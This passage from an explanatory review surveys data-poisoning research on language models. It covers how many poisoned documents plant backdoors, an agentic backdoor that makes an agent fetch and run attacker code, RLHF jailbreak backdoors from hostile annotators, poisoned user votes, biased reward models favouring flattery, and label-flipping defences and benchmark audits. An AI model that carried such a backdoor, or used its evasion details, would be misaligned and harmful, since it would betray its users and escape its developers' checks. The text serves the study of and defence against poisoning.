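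To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary pieces of text to continue, with and without the trigger at the end. They compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high for gibberish because each token is unlikely to follow the ones before it. They judged that a rise of 50 was enough to indicate noticeably damaged text.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor in models of any size. With 250, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 in every size, while text without the trigger remained normal. In charts published by Anthropic, the increase with 250 documents was about 240 in the smallest model and 400 to 500 in the two largest. With 500 documents, the increase ended between about 355 and 460 in all four sizes. The backdoor generally took hold after a model had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless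 of how much clean text came between them.

### Why count and percentage give opposite pictures

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table below shows that total as a share of each standard dataset. The last column shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach the 0.1% share that Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments.

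| Model size | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

If an attack's success depended on the percentage of training data that is poisoned, larger models would be safer. An attacker who needed to poison 0.0035% of the data would have to supply about 5,400 documents for the largest model, nearly 22 times as many as for the smallest. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the extra data gives no protection. More data may help the attacker, because a developer who collects 22 times as much text has to draw on more sources, and any of them could contain the 250 documents.

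The 2024 results also make more sense as counts than as percentages. Zhang and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor by poisoning 0.001% of the training data, while in the later study a larger share, 0.0014% (100 documents), failed to backdoor the 600-million-parameter model. But the successful attack used a million poisoned tokens and the failed one only 168,000. The comparison is rough because the documents differed in format and the teams measured success differently.

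Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting more of them in each batch, the group of texts processed before each adjustment to the model, made each example less effective. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour. If so, one enormous poisoned page might have less effect than its length suggests.

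In fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, as the hospital does with its downloaded model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages using a total of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In all three cases, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. A few people with patient accounts could write that many messages. But the researchers wrote both the question and the answer in each example, whereas a patient writes only the message.

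However, the threshold varies with the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. In the smallest dataset, the number of examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90.

Further clean training weakened the backdoors. Continued training on ordinary text slowly reduced the attack's success rate in Pythia. Training that contradicted the planted behaviour worked much faster. About a hundred examples of German questions with English answers brought the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and up to 2,000 such examples brought it close to zero in Pythia. This defence needs few examples, but the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. A developer facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which examples to write. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic later training.

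### Medical misinformation

An attack without a trigger has to compete with genuine text on the same subject. Alber and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They used a language model to write false medical articles and tested the attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material with misinformation. Models trained on the altered data gave more false answers on those topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

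The team then reduced the dose. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes their result for vaccines, which was that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) increased harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles they used cost US$5 to generate. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose. That figure includes any wrong answers that a clean model would also have given, so the increase is a better measure of the poison's effect.

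The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than US$100. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much data, which assumes that the attacker needs a constant share of the data. If the 250-document result applied here, 2,000 articles might still be enough. A constant share is the safer assumption for this attack, because a larger dataset would probably also contain a larger amount of accurate text about vaccines, and nobody has shown that a fixed number of false articles can overcome any amount of true ones.

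Five standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, because the compromised models performed about as well on them as clean ones. Neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt repaired the models. Alber's team therefore developed software that picks out medical terms in a model's output and compares the claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The software runs on consumer-grade hardware in close to real time, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers worked.

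*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the software caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with a precision of 81.3%. It therefore missed about 8 in 100 harmful items, and about 19 in 100 warnings were false alarms. In a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the test, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings. The check can catch honest mistakes as well as planted ones, but it leaves the model unchanged and needs a reliable source of facts. It would be little help against a backdoor that produces a harmful action instead of a false statement.

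### Planting an action in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoned web text can plant a harmful action that survives all the later training, which had been unclear until then. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The later training was clean and had three stages: example conversations, human preferences, and rewards for completing tasks. In response to a trigger, the backdoored agent would download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled.

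The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some showed the attack as a conversation in which the user gave a trigger and the assistant replied with the harmful command. Others described the rule linking the trigger to the command in technical prose, as if it were a normal part of some software. The researchers also tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee's own request might include.

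At a dose of 0.1%, the documents that described the rule in prose led the 4-billion-parameter agent to produce the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that contained such a file path. The imitation conversations reached only 3.2%. With the rare characters as the trigger, the figures were 10.5% and zero. Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than a single-attempt test would. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to a success rate of about 8% per attempt. But an attacker may need the command to run only once, and a working agent may encounter the trigger many times.

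Later clean training barely changed the success rate of the file-path backdoor, which was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose documents had taught the model something like a fact about which action a situation requires, and that training on tool use did not correct it. This would also explain the difference from the German experiment, in which the clean examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour. A developer who tested only immediately after pretraining could easily have missed the backdoor, because the model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations.

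The attack worked better on larger models. The file-path backdoor succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, although all three were trained on the same poisoned data.

The 0.1% dose, however, consisted of about 500,000 short documents, far more than 250. When the team cut it to 2,500 and used the rare-character trigger, the largest agent responded on only 1.4% of prompts. A dose 20 times larger produced a slightly lower rate, 0.8%, which the researchers attribute to chance because they trained only one model at each of these doses. The result shows that a trace of the behaviour can survive at a low dose, but not how many documents a reliable attack would need. It also gives little reason to expect that 250 documents would be enough for every behaviour.

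Filtering would be difficult because the prose documents look like ordinary technical notes and the file paths are not suspicious on their own. The team recommends giving more weight to trusted sources, which requires records of where each text came from and who could have changed it. They did not measure how much poison such records would keep out. They consider it more practical to check the agent's actions, for instance by running it in a restricted environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. They did not test this defence either, but it could stop the harmful command whatever had triggered it, though it would also slow the agent down and make it less useful.

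### When the share matters and filters fail

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked one model to answer ordinary questions concisely while privately favouring a target such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism. They deleted every answer that openly referred to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The remaining answers look harmless, such as one that explains an API as "A software intermediary." Yet many of the fine-tuned models named the target when asked for their favourite country or religion.

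In tests with Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000, a 40% share in both cases. Draganov and colleagues contrast this with Souly's results, but the two experiments tested different things. The Catholicism attack had no rare trigger, and the clean examples taught the model to answer the same kinds of question without the bias. Both results fit the idea that clean data protects a model only where it contradicts what the poisoned examples teach.

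An attacker must also control far more of the training data for this method than for a backdoor in web text. In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased model. That might happen if the hospital bought a whole training set from one supplier, but a patient with a portal account could not do it.

None of the 11 defences the team applied to the data reliably stopped the attack. In one, they told a language model exactly how the poisoning worked and asked it to remove suspicious examples. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. However, *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) reports that rewriting training samples before fine-tuning mitigates backdoors. The results may differ because rewriting can destroy the exact words of a trigger, whereas a faint preference spread over thousands of answers doesn't depend on particular wording. Rewriting also requires a model to process every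 sample, which is practical for 52,000 short answers but much less so for hundreds of billions of tokens.

Draganov's team sometimes exposed the bias by examining the finished models instead. The team questioned the models directly, gave them the start of a revealing sentence to complete, and had another model interrogate them. These audits worked less well when the bias appeared only after a password, since an auditor who doesn't know the password may never see it.

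Dedicated backdoor detectors have similar problems. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a filter that looks for words strongly associated with one label. This suits a message sorter but not a chatbot, whose training text has no such labels. Methods that alter or check text while the model is in use add computing time to each request. An earlier training method for chatbots requires the defender to know which part of the model's behaviour the attacker has targeted.

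### From the laboratory to a real training run

The experimenters could all put the poison straight into the training set. A real attacker has to publish the text where a developer will collect it and hope that it survives cleaning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows this process for content that third parties add to web pages. Anthropic argues that getting text into the training set has always been the main obstacle, more than the number of documents, because an attacker who can guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

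An attack that needs few documents can succeed even if most of the attacker's documents never reach the training data. If 250 are enough and an attacker publishes 2,500, the developer's collection and filtering must keep out more than nine in ten. A filter that strict would also discard good text. If it wrongly removed one document in a thousand from a collection of 260 million, the developer would lose 260,000 harmless documents to remove a few thousand poisoned ones. That loss might be acceptable for a known type of poison such as gibberish, but no one has shown that a filter could be so accurate against false claims in fluent English.

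The largest model in the pretraining experiments also had only 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger than their own. It is unknown whether 250 documents of the same length would still plant a backdoor in a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, where they would make up about 0.000004% of the data. The trend so far gives no reason to expect that size alone will protect a model. But the most consistent results come from training models to produce gibberish after a fixed string, which is unusually easy to learn and measure.

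Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers of large models learn more about poisoning by planting harmless backdoors in their own training runs. The developers would use several amounts of poisoned data and check which backdoors still work after training.

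## Experiments that corrupt labels or plant bias

Unlike the attackers in the pretraining experiments, a hostile labeller doesn't need to add text to the training data. Researchers studied wrong labels long before chatbots, but mostly as accidental errors, and many methods that work against those errors fail when someone mislabels data deliberately.

### Three ways to get 150 labels wrong

Label noise is random if every label has the same chance of being wrong, as roughly happens when a tired nurse sometimes clicks the wrong button. It is class-dependent if labellers get one class wrong more often than another. The hospital's contractor might well produce class-dependent noise, because staff paid by the piece have a reason to click "routine" whenever a message needs thought. Attackers choose labels for their effect on the model, so their changes needn't follow either pattern.

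Suppose the hospital uses only two classes, urgent and routine, and trains on 1,000 messages, 100 about each of ten complaints. Four complaints are always urgent and five are always routine. Dizziness is urgent in 70 messages and routine in 30. A simple model gives each message the most common training label for its complaint. Trained on correct labels, it gets only the 30 routine dizziness messages wrong, an error rate of 3%. The table shows the error rate on new messages in the same proportions when 150 of the training labels are wrong.

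| Which labels are wrong | Effect on the training data | Error on new messages |
|---|---|---|
| 150 at random | About 15 wrong per complaint, so every majority survives | 3% |
| 150 at random among urgent messages | Dizziness drops from 70 urgent labels to about 48 and becomes routine | 7% |
| 150 that an attacker chooses | Dizziness and two of the always-urgent complaints become routine | 27% |

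Random errors are spread thinly, so correct labels outnumber them. Errors confined to one class can reverse the majority for a complaint where it was already narrow. The attacker makes just enough changes to reverse the majority for three complaints, which takes only 123 of the 150 changes (21 for dizziness and 51 for each of the other two). An attacker targeting only chest pain could reverse its majority with 51 changes, about 5% of the labels.

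Real models don't count votes complaint by complaint, so these percentages won't apply to them. But the ordering does seem to hold, and researchers first measured it on a much older kind of classifier.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on both sides. Only the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine its position, so moving the others slightly changes nothing. If a flipped label puts an example on the wrong side, the boundary may shift.

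*BadLabel* (2023) traces label flipping to a 2010 study in which Barreno and colleagues labeled harmless emails as spam. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tried both random and deliberately chosen flips in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), and that the chosen flips did damage even when the training method was designed to be robust.

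The same three researchers, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, went further the next year in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They trained classifiers on 100 images to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. They then took an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and adjusted its pixels in whatever direction most increased the classifier's error. In the runs they show, adding that one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack requires control of both the image and its label, whereas the hospital's contractor controls only the labels. The team noted that an attacker may not control the label if trusted people assign it.

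The fairest comparison for the contractor's case therefore changes only the labels. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, posted in 2022 but written about eight years earlier) made this comparison on five real datasets, using 500 training examples from each. With 20% of the labels flipped, its four designed attacks raised the error rate to almost 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The error rate hardly reached 30% when the flips were random or followed either of two crude rules, which picked the examples nearest to the boundary or farthest from it. One of the designed attacks tended to flip examples that the clean model had classified confidently, and it coordinated the flips to rotate the boundary.

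These attackers knew the whole training set and the learning algorithm. The contractor's staff know their own batch and perhaps little else, so the figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. *BadLabel* later extended designed label flips to deep neural networks with many classes, to challenge training methods meant to tolerate label noise.

### How a preference becomes a reward

A chatbot's answer rarely has one correct label. Developers instead show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. A standard formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

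P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 points higher than B, the probability that a person chooses A is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices more probable, so a flipped label pushes the two scores in the wrong direction.

The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model to earn higher scores while staying close to its starting point. This way, a few thousand human choices can influence answers that no human compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut that trains the language model directly on the choices, with no separate reward model.

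Preference data can bias a reward model even when nobody has tampered with it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed in features such as excessive agreement with the user, padding or vagueness. The models' preferences conflicted with those of most people in 39.4% of evaluations, and the paper suggests that ordinary training magnifies slight biases in the data. Training might also magnify a bias planted by an attacker, which would be hard to distinguish from the many accidental ones.

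### Hostile annotators

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who wants a chatbot to refuse harmful requests except when they contain a secret word. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which the person who wrote each prompt also picked the less harmful of two answers. In some of these comparisons, they added the secret word to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

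The reward model was easy to corrupt. A version with 7 billion parameters, trained on clean data, scored the safer answer higher in about 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger word. After training with 212 poisoned comparisons, 0.5% of the data, it did so in only 42.5% of pairs with the word. Its accuracy without the word was 74.5%, so the developer's usual test would have shown a slight improvement.

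Getting the backdoor into the language model took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. In models of both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, it appeared only once 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. The malicious annotator does not see or label the answers in the second stage of RLHF, so the attack depends on the corrupted reward model. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some poisoned labels for the same reason it tolerates honest disagreement between annotators, which is common in this kind of labelling. Poisoning 3% was enough when they ran the second stage twice over the data, or when they poisoned only prompts about murder, though the murder-only backdoor generalised poorly to other subjects.

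Once the full backdoor was in place, it worked on harmful topics absent from the poisoned examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not generalise this way. RLHF therefore made the attack harder to carry out but more useful to the attacker if it succeeded.

The researchers called corrupting 5% of the comparisons probably impractical. That may be right for one annotator among hundreds, but a contractor that supplies a tenth of the comparisons could reach 5% by corrupting half of its own. However, the experiment favoured the attacker, because it had no quality checks and used the same prompts in both stages.

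Later attacks succeeded with smaller doses. *SAFER* (2025) reports that Pathmanathan and colleagues planted backdoors through DPO with 0.5% poisoned preference data, and that another team manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of labels and got past conventional defences. The backdoor studies used different attacks and measures of success, so DPO's lack of a second stage may not explain the difference in their doses.

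Some planted behaviour is less serious than helping with crimes. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, in which an annotator's flipped preferences made a model write unusually long answers after a trigger word, which would raise the owner's computing bill. The same paper describes PoisonBench, a set of tests across many models, which found that the effect of poisoned preferences was "log-linear". If the effect grows with the logarithm of the share of poisoned data, raising that share from 0.1% to 1% adds about as much as raising it from 1% to 10%, so an attacker gains the most from the first few bad labels.

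### Votes from ordinary users

Many chatbots ask users to vote answers up or down, and some developers train on the votes. Users have less control over this training data than annotators do, because the model writes the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) overcame this limit by prompting a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then voting up the false one whenever it appeared. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public feedback dataset.

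One false claim concerned an invented animal, the "wag". Given a choice between two statements, the model originally picked the false one 5% of the time. After training it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the test question. The model's general ability stayed about the same. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 51% result means that the model no longer favored the true statement, but it doesn't show that the model had adopted the false one.

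When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or about a false piece of financial news, the attack mostly failed, even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to plant. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model switched off a security check on web connections in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to overwrite a fact. This seems plausible, since insecure code is common on the web and mentions of wags are rare.

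The team's main runs used a training method that learns from single votes. With direct preference optimization (DPO), the model made the false choice about the animal about 11% of the time and gave poisoned open answers 5% of the time. The team describes these effects as comparable, but 11% is far below 51%. The choice of training method may protect a model more than the team acknowledges.

According to the abstract, a single user could do this. In the main experiment, that user supplied a tenth of all the feedback, which is hard to imagine on a service with millions of users. The dilution test is more worrying because, with 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% when there were no poisoned examples.

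### What fixes the number of flips

Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share. Their explanation is that the ordinary feedback didn't cancel the false claims because it was about other things. Souly and colleagues reached the same conclusion about pretraining, and this explanation also fits their results.

A mathematical analysis gives some support to this reading. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied DPO in a simplified model that can only adjust the weights on a fixed set of features. Flipping one comparison then shifts the training signal by a fixed amount, whatever state the model has reached. The attacker's task is to find comparisons whose shifts add up to the desired change. The number of flips must be at least

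G / (2β)

where G is the strength with which the honest data pulls the model away from the attacker's target, and β is a training setting that scales the effect of each comparison. If G is 40 and β is 0.1, no attack with fewer than 200 flips can hit the target exactly. The real number may be higher, because the available comparisons may not push in the right direction, and some targets may be out of reach altogether.

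G is a sum over the dataset. Doubling the number of honest comparisons that contradict the target roughly doubles G and the minimum number of flips, so in this case the share of flipped comparisons matters. Adding comparisons on unrelated subjects hardly changes G, so the attacker needs about as many flips as before. Rando and Tramèr's 5% result can't show whether the share or the number matters for real chatbots, because they poisoned a dataset of only one size, in which 5% equals 2,100 comparisons.

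A careful attacker may also need to corrupt less data than published experiments used. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method that starts with an existing set of malicious labels and searches for another set that would produce the same reward model with fewer flipped labels.

### Measuring a planted bias

The simplest measure of bias injection is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

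gap = (share of group A approved) − (share of group B approved)

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan records, 500 each from groups A and B, and approved 250 applicants in each group, so the approval rates are equal. An attacker who changes 50 of group B's approvals to refusals alters 5% of all labels and lowers group B's approval rate from 50% to 40%, which opens a gap of 10 percentage points.

Overall accuracy barely changes, as with the hospital's Portuguese messages. A model that reproduced the altered labels exactly would still agree with the honest decisions in 95% of cases, which most banks would consider a good score. Monitoring the total number of approvals wouldn't help much either, because the attacker could turn 25 approvals into refusals in group B and 25 refusals into approvals in group A. That would also open a 10-point gap while leaving the overall approval rate at exactly 50%.

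Whether a gap in the labels produces a gap in the model's decisions depends partly on which labels the attacker changes. If the 50 refusals fall at random among group B's 250 approved applicants, four out of five similar applicants still have an approval, and a model that predicts the likeliest decision may approve them all. But if 90 of the 250 have short credit histories and the attacker puts all 50 changes there, refusals outnumber approvals 50 to 40 in that subgroup, and the model may refuse all 90. If it does, group B's approval rate would drop to 32% and the gap would be 18 points, with the same 5% of labels changed. The model would need some way to tell the groups apart, but a postcode is often enough.

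Researchers began to design attacks on this kind of measure in 2020, when Solans, Biggio and Castillo proposed one in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*. Mehrabi and colleagues proposed two more that year in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* and compared all three on three real datasets. One of their attacks chooses poisoned data to increase a weighted combination of error and unfairness, and the attacker can adjust the weights. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would presumably put most of the weight on unfairness, because the owner is most likely to notice a drop in accuracy.

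### Slants in language models

A language model seldom approves or refuses anything, so researchers look for a slant in what it writes. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a team added politically left-leaning or right-leaning answers to the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. Adding between 100 and 500 such answers was enough to slant the model's responses, even to questions outside the training examples. A reviewer checking a sample of the data might accept every such answer, because an opinionated reply about taxes is not an error in the way that a wrong diagnosis is.

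For commercial bias, the equivalent of the loan gap is a comparison between two rivals. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* compares Citroën with Renault, Boeing with Airbus, and Pfizer with Moderna. It tests a trained model on pairs of sentences that differ only in having the company names swapped, and checks which version the model assigns a higher probability. This can reveal a preference too weak to appear in most conversations. The test needs a clean model for comparison, because ordinary web text may already favour one of the companies.

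Demographic bias is harder to measure in a chatbot, which usually has no record of who is asking. Language or dialect can serve as a proxy for demographic group, as Portuguese did at the hospital. A tester can make the same request in two dialects and compare how often each gets a useful answer, although translating a request without changing its meaning takes skill.

### Defences and colluding labellers

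The best-known defence is to have several people label each item and take the majority. If three people each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. Similarly, if a tenth of the labellers are hostile and working together, and the software assigns people at random, they form the majority on 2.8% of items. Using five labellers per item would cut that to 0.9%, at a much higher cost. If 30% of labellers are hostile, they form the majority on 22% of items with three labellers each.

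Control of 2.8% of items is less than the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt the language model, but well above the 0.5% that corrupted the reward model. The calculation also assumes that items are assigned at random. If labellers can pick their own tasks, or one person can open twenty accounts, the colluders can concentrate on the items they care about and win every vote. User feedback is especially vulnerable to this. A developer can cap the number of votes that count from each account, but a cap wouldn't stop a hundred accounts from casting one vote each.

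Rando and Tramèr mention a cheaper arrangement in which one annotator writes the prompt and another ranks the answers. If 10% of annotators are hostile and the pairing is random, both would be hostile in only about 1% of comparisons.

Agreement checks look for labellers who often differ from their colleagues. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

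Two nurses who each mark 90% of messages as routine would agree 82% of the time by chance, so if they agree 91% of the time, κ is only 0.5. Measuring agreement is a good way to find people who click at random. But a saboteur who changes 40 chest-pain labels out of 4,000 lowers their own agreement by about one percentage point, well within the range of honest differences. If colluders form the majority on an item, the honest labeller is the one who disagrees, and a system that automatically removes outliers could remove the most reliable nurse.

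Managers can also plant test questions whose answers they already know. If a labeller corrupts a fraction f of all answers at random, the probability that none of their answers to n planted questions is corrupted is (1 − f)^n. For 50 planted questions, that is about 8% when f is 5% and 61% when f is 1%. A saboteur who corrupts only chest-pain messages, or only those with an odd phrase, will pass every time unless the test questions include such messages. Colluding labellers can also compare the questions they were given, and a question that several of them have seen is probably planted.

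Some training methods try to correct for label noise instead of removing it. Suppose the bank learns that 10% of all true approvals in its records have become refusals, but not whose approvals they were. It can divide each group's recorded approval rate by 0.9 to estimate the true rate. This works for accidental errors that affect both groups equally. In the loan example, the attacker made errors more common in group B, so the correction gives wrong estimates. It raises group A's rate from 50% to 55.6% and group B's from 40% to 44.4%, which widens the gap from 10 points to 11.1. Correcting only group B, using its actual error rate of 20%, would restore its approval rate to 50%, but the bank could only learn that error rate from records it trusts.

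Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a different defense that doesn't require finding the saboteur. They show that each flip has a fixed effect, which lets them calculate before training how much influence flipping each comparison would have. They then discard the K comparisons whose flips would have the most influence, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A gentler version gives these comparisons less weight instead of discarding them.

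They prove a limit on how far any K flips can then move the training signal from its clean value. The limit covers every possible choice of K flips, so it holds whether or not the labellers collude. None of the voting schemes can guarantee this. The developer has to guess K and loses K comparisons, all of which may have been honest. The method helps most when flips concentrate on a few very influential comparisons. If all comparisons have similar influence, the attacker can flip others instead. The proofs cover the same simplified model as their attack, and their experiments with more complex models were small and preliminary.

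Checking error rates separately for each group can reveal tampering that averages conceal, though it can't prevent it. In the loan example, a model that reproduced the altered labels would have an error rate of 0% in group A and 10% in group B. The bank would have to measure these rates against decisions that the attacker couldn't alter. The hospital could ask two senior nurses to relabel 300 Portuguese messages. If the model's true error rate on such messages were 20%, the sample would usually give a figure between about 15% and 25%, well above an overall rate of a few per cent. With only 30 messages, the range would be roughly 6% to 34%, so harm is easiest to miss in the smallest groups.

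This check still works if the contractor's staff collude, provided the senior nurses are not involved. However, it will almost certainly miss a backdoor, because a sample of 300 ordinary messages is very unlikely to contain the trigger.

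## Audits of real datasets and labelling work

Unlike researchers who corrupt labels for an experiment, the owner of a real dataset doesn't know which labels are wrong. Rechecking every label would take about as much work as labelling everything again, so auditors usually use a model to flag suspicious labels and ask people to check only those.

### How auditors find wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. They had models predict labels for examples the models had not trained on, and looked for predictions that confidently disagreed with the given labels. Their technique allows for people confusing some classes more than others. A tiger is more likely to be mislabelled as a cheetah than as a CD player. The software estimates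 how many labels in the set are wrong and flags that many, starting with those where the model scores another label furthest above the given one. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each of a sample in the two largest sets. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, which put the error rate across the ten sets at at least 3.3%. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a very large collection of sketches. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%. Most workers agreed on a single replacement label for fewer than half of these. Many of the other photographs showed several things, so no single label would have been right.

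Flagging also misses many wrong labels. Experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, including 1,000 that the software had not flagged, and spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with five for the crowd workers. They found that 16% of the unflagged images had wrong labels. Because the software had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, the team concluded that the true error rate was closer to 20%. By that estimate, the software had flagged less than a third of the wrong labels.

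Auditors of language-model benchmarks can compare the answers of many models. On a sound question, stronger models match the reference answer more often than weaker ones. If they match it less often, the reference answer is probably wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks and fitted two curves to the results for each question. One curve assumes that an arbitrarily strong model would always match the reference answer, and the other that it never would:

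score = (fit of the "never" curve) − (fit of the "always" curve)

A positive score marks a question as suspect. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4, to decide which reference answers were wrong, based on the judgments of several other models. It classed the reference answers to 95% of the 200 highest-scoring questions as wrong. This figure therefore measures agreement with strong models, and human experts might have reached a different one.

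An audit's results can change a great deal depending on which model or person checks the labels. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), an audit of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs. One model confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three models agreed on only 118, and all three on only 38. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), model judges missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. *Jais 3* (2026), which audits Arabic benchmarks, sensibly treats a strong model's failure on a question as a reason to review the question, but not as evidence of a defect.

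### Recent audits of language-model benchmarks

Gema and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a long-established multiple-choice test covering many subjects, contain errors. Audits of newer and harder benchmarks have found much higher error rates.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts and models check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined two benchmarks that test whether a system can turn a question in ordinary language into a database query. The AI company OpenAI audited two sets of programming tasks, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The research organisation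 Epoch AI corrected its own collection of advanced mathematics problems, as recorded in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | All 2,500 questions | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain | Zhai and colleagues |
| BIRD Mini-Dev (database queries) | 498 questions | 52.8% wrong or ambiguous | Jin and Zhu |
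| Spider 2.0-Snow (database queries) | The 121 questions with public answers | 62.8% wrong or ambiguous | Jin and Zhu |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them | 59.4% flawed | OpenAI |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 731 public tasks | About 30% broken | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | The full collection | Errors in 42% of problems | Epoch AI |

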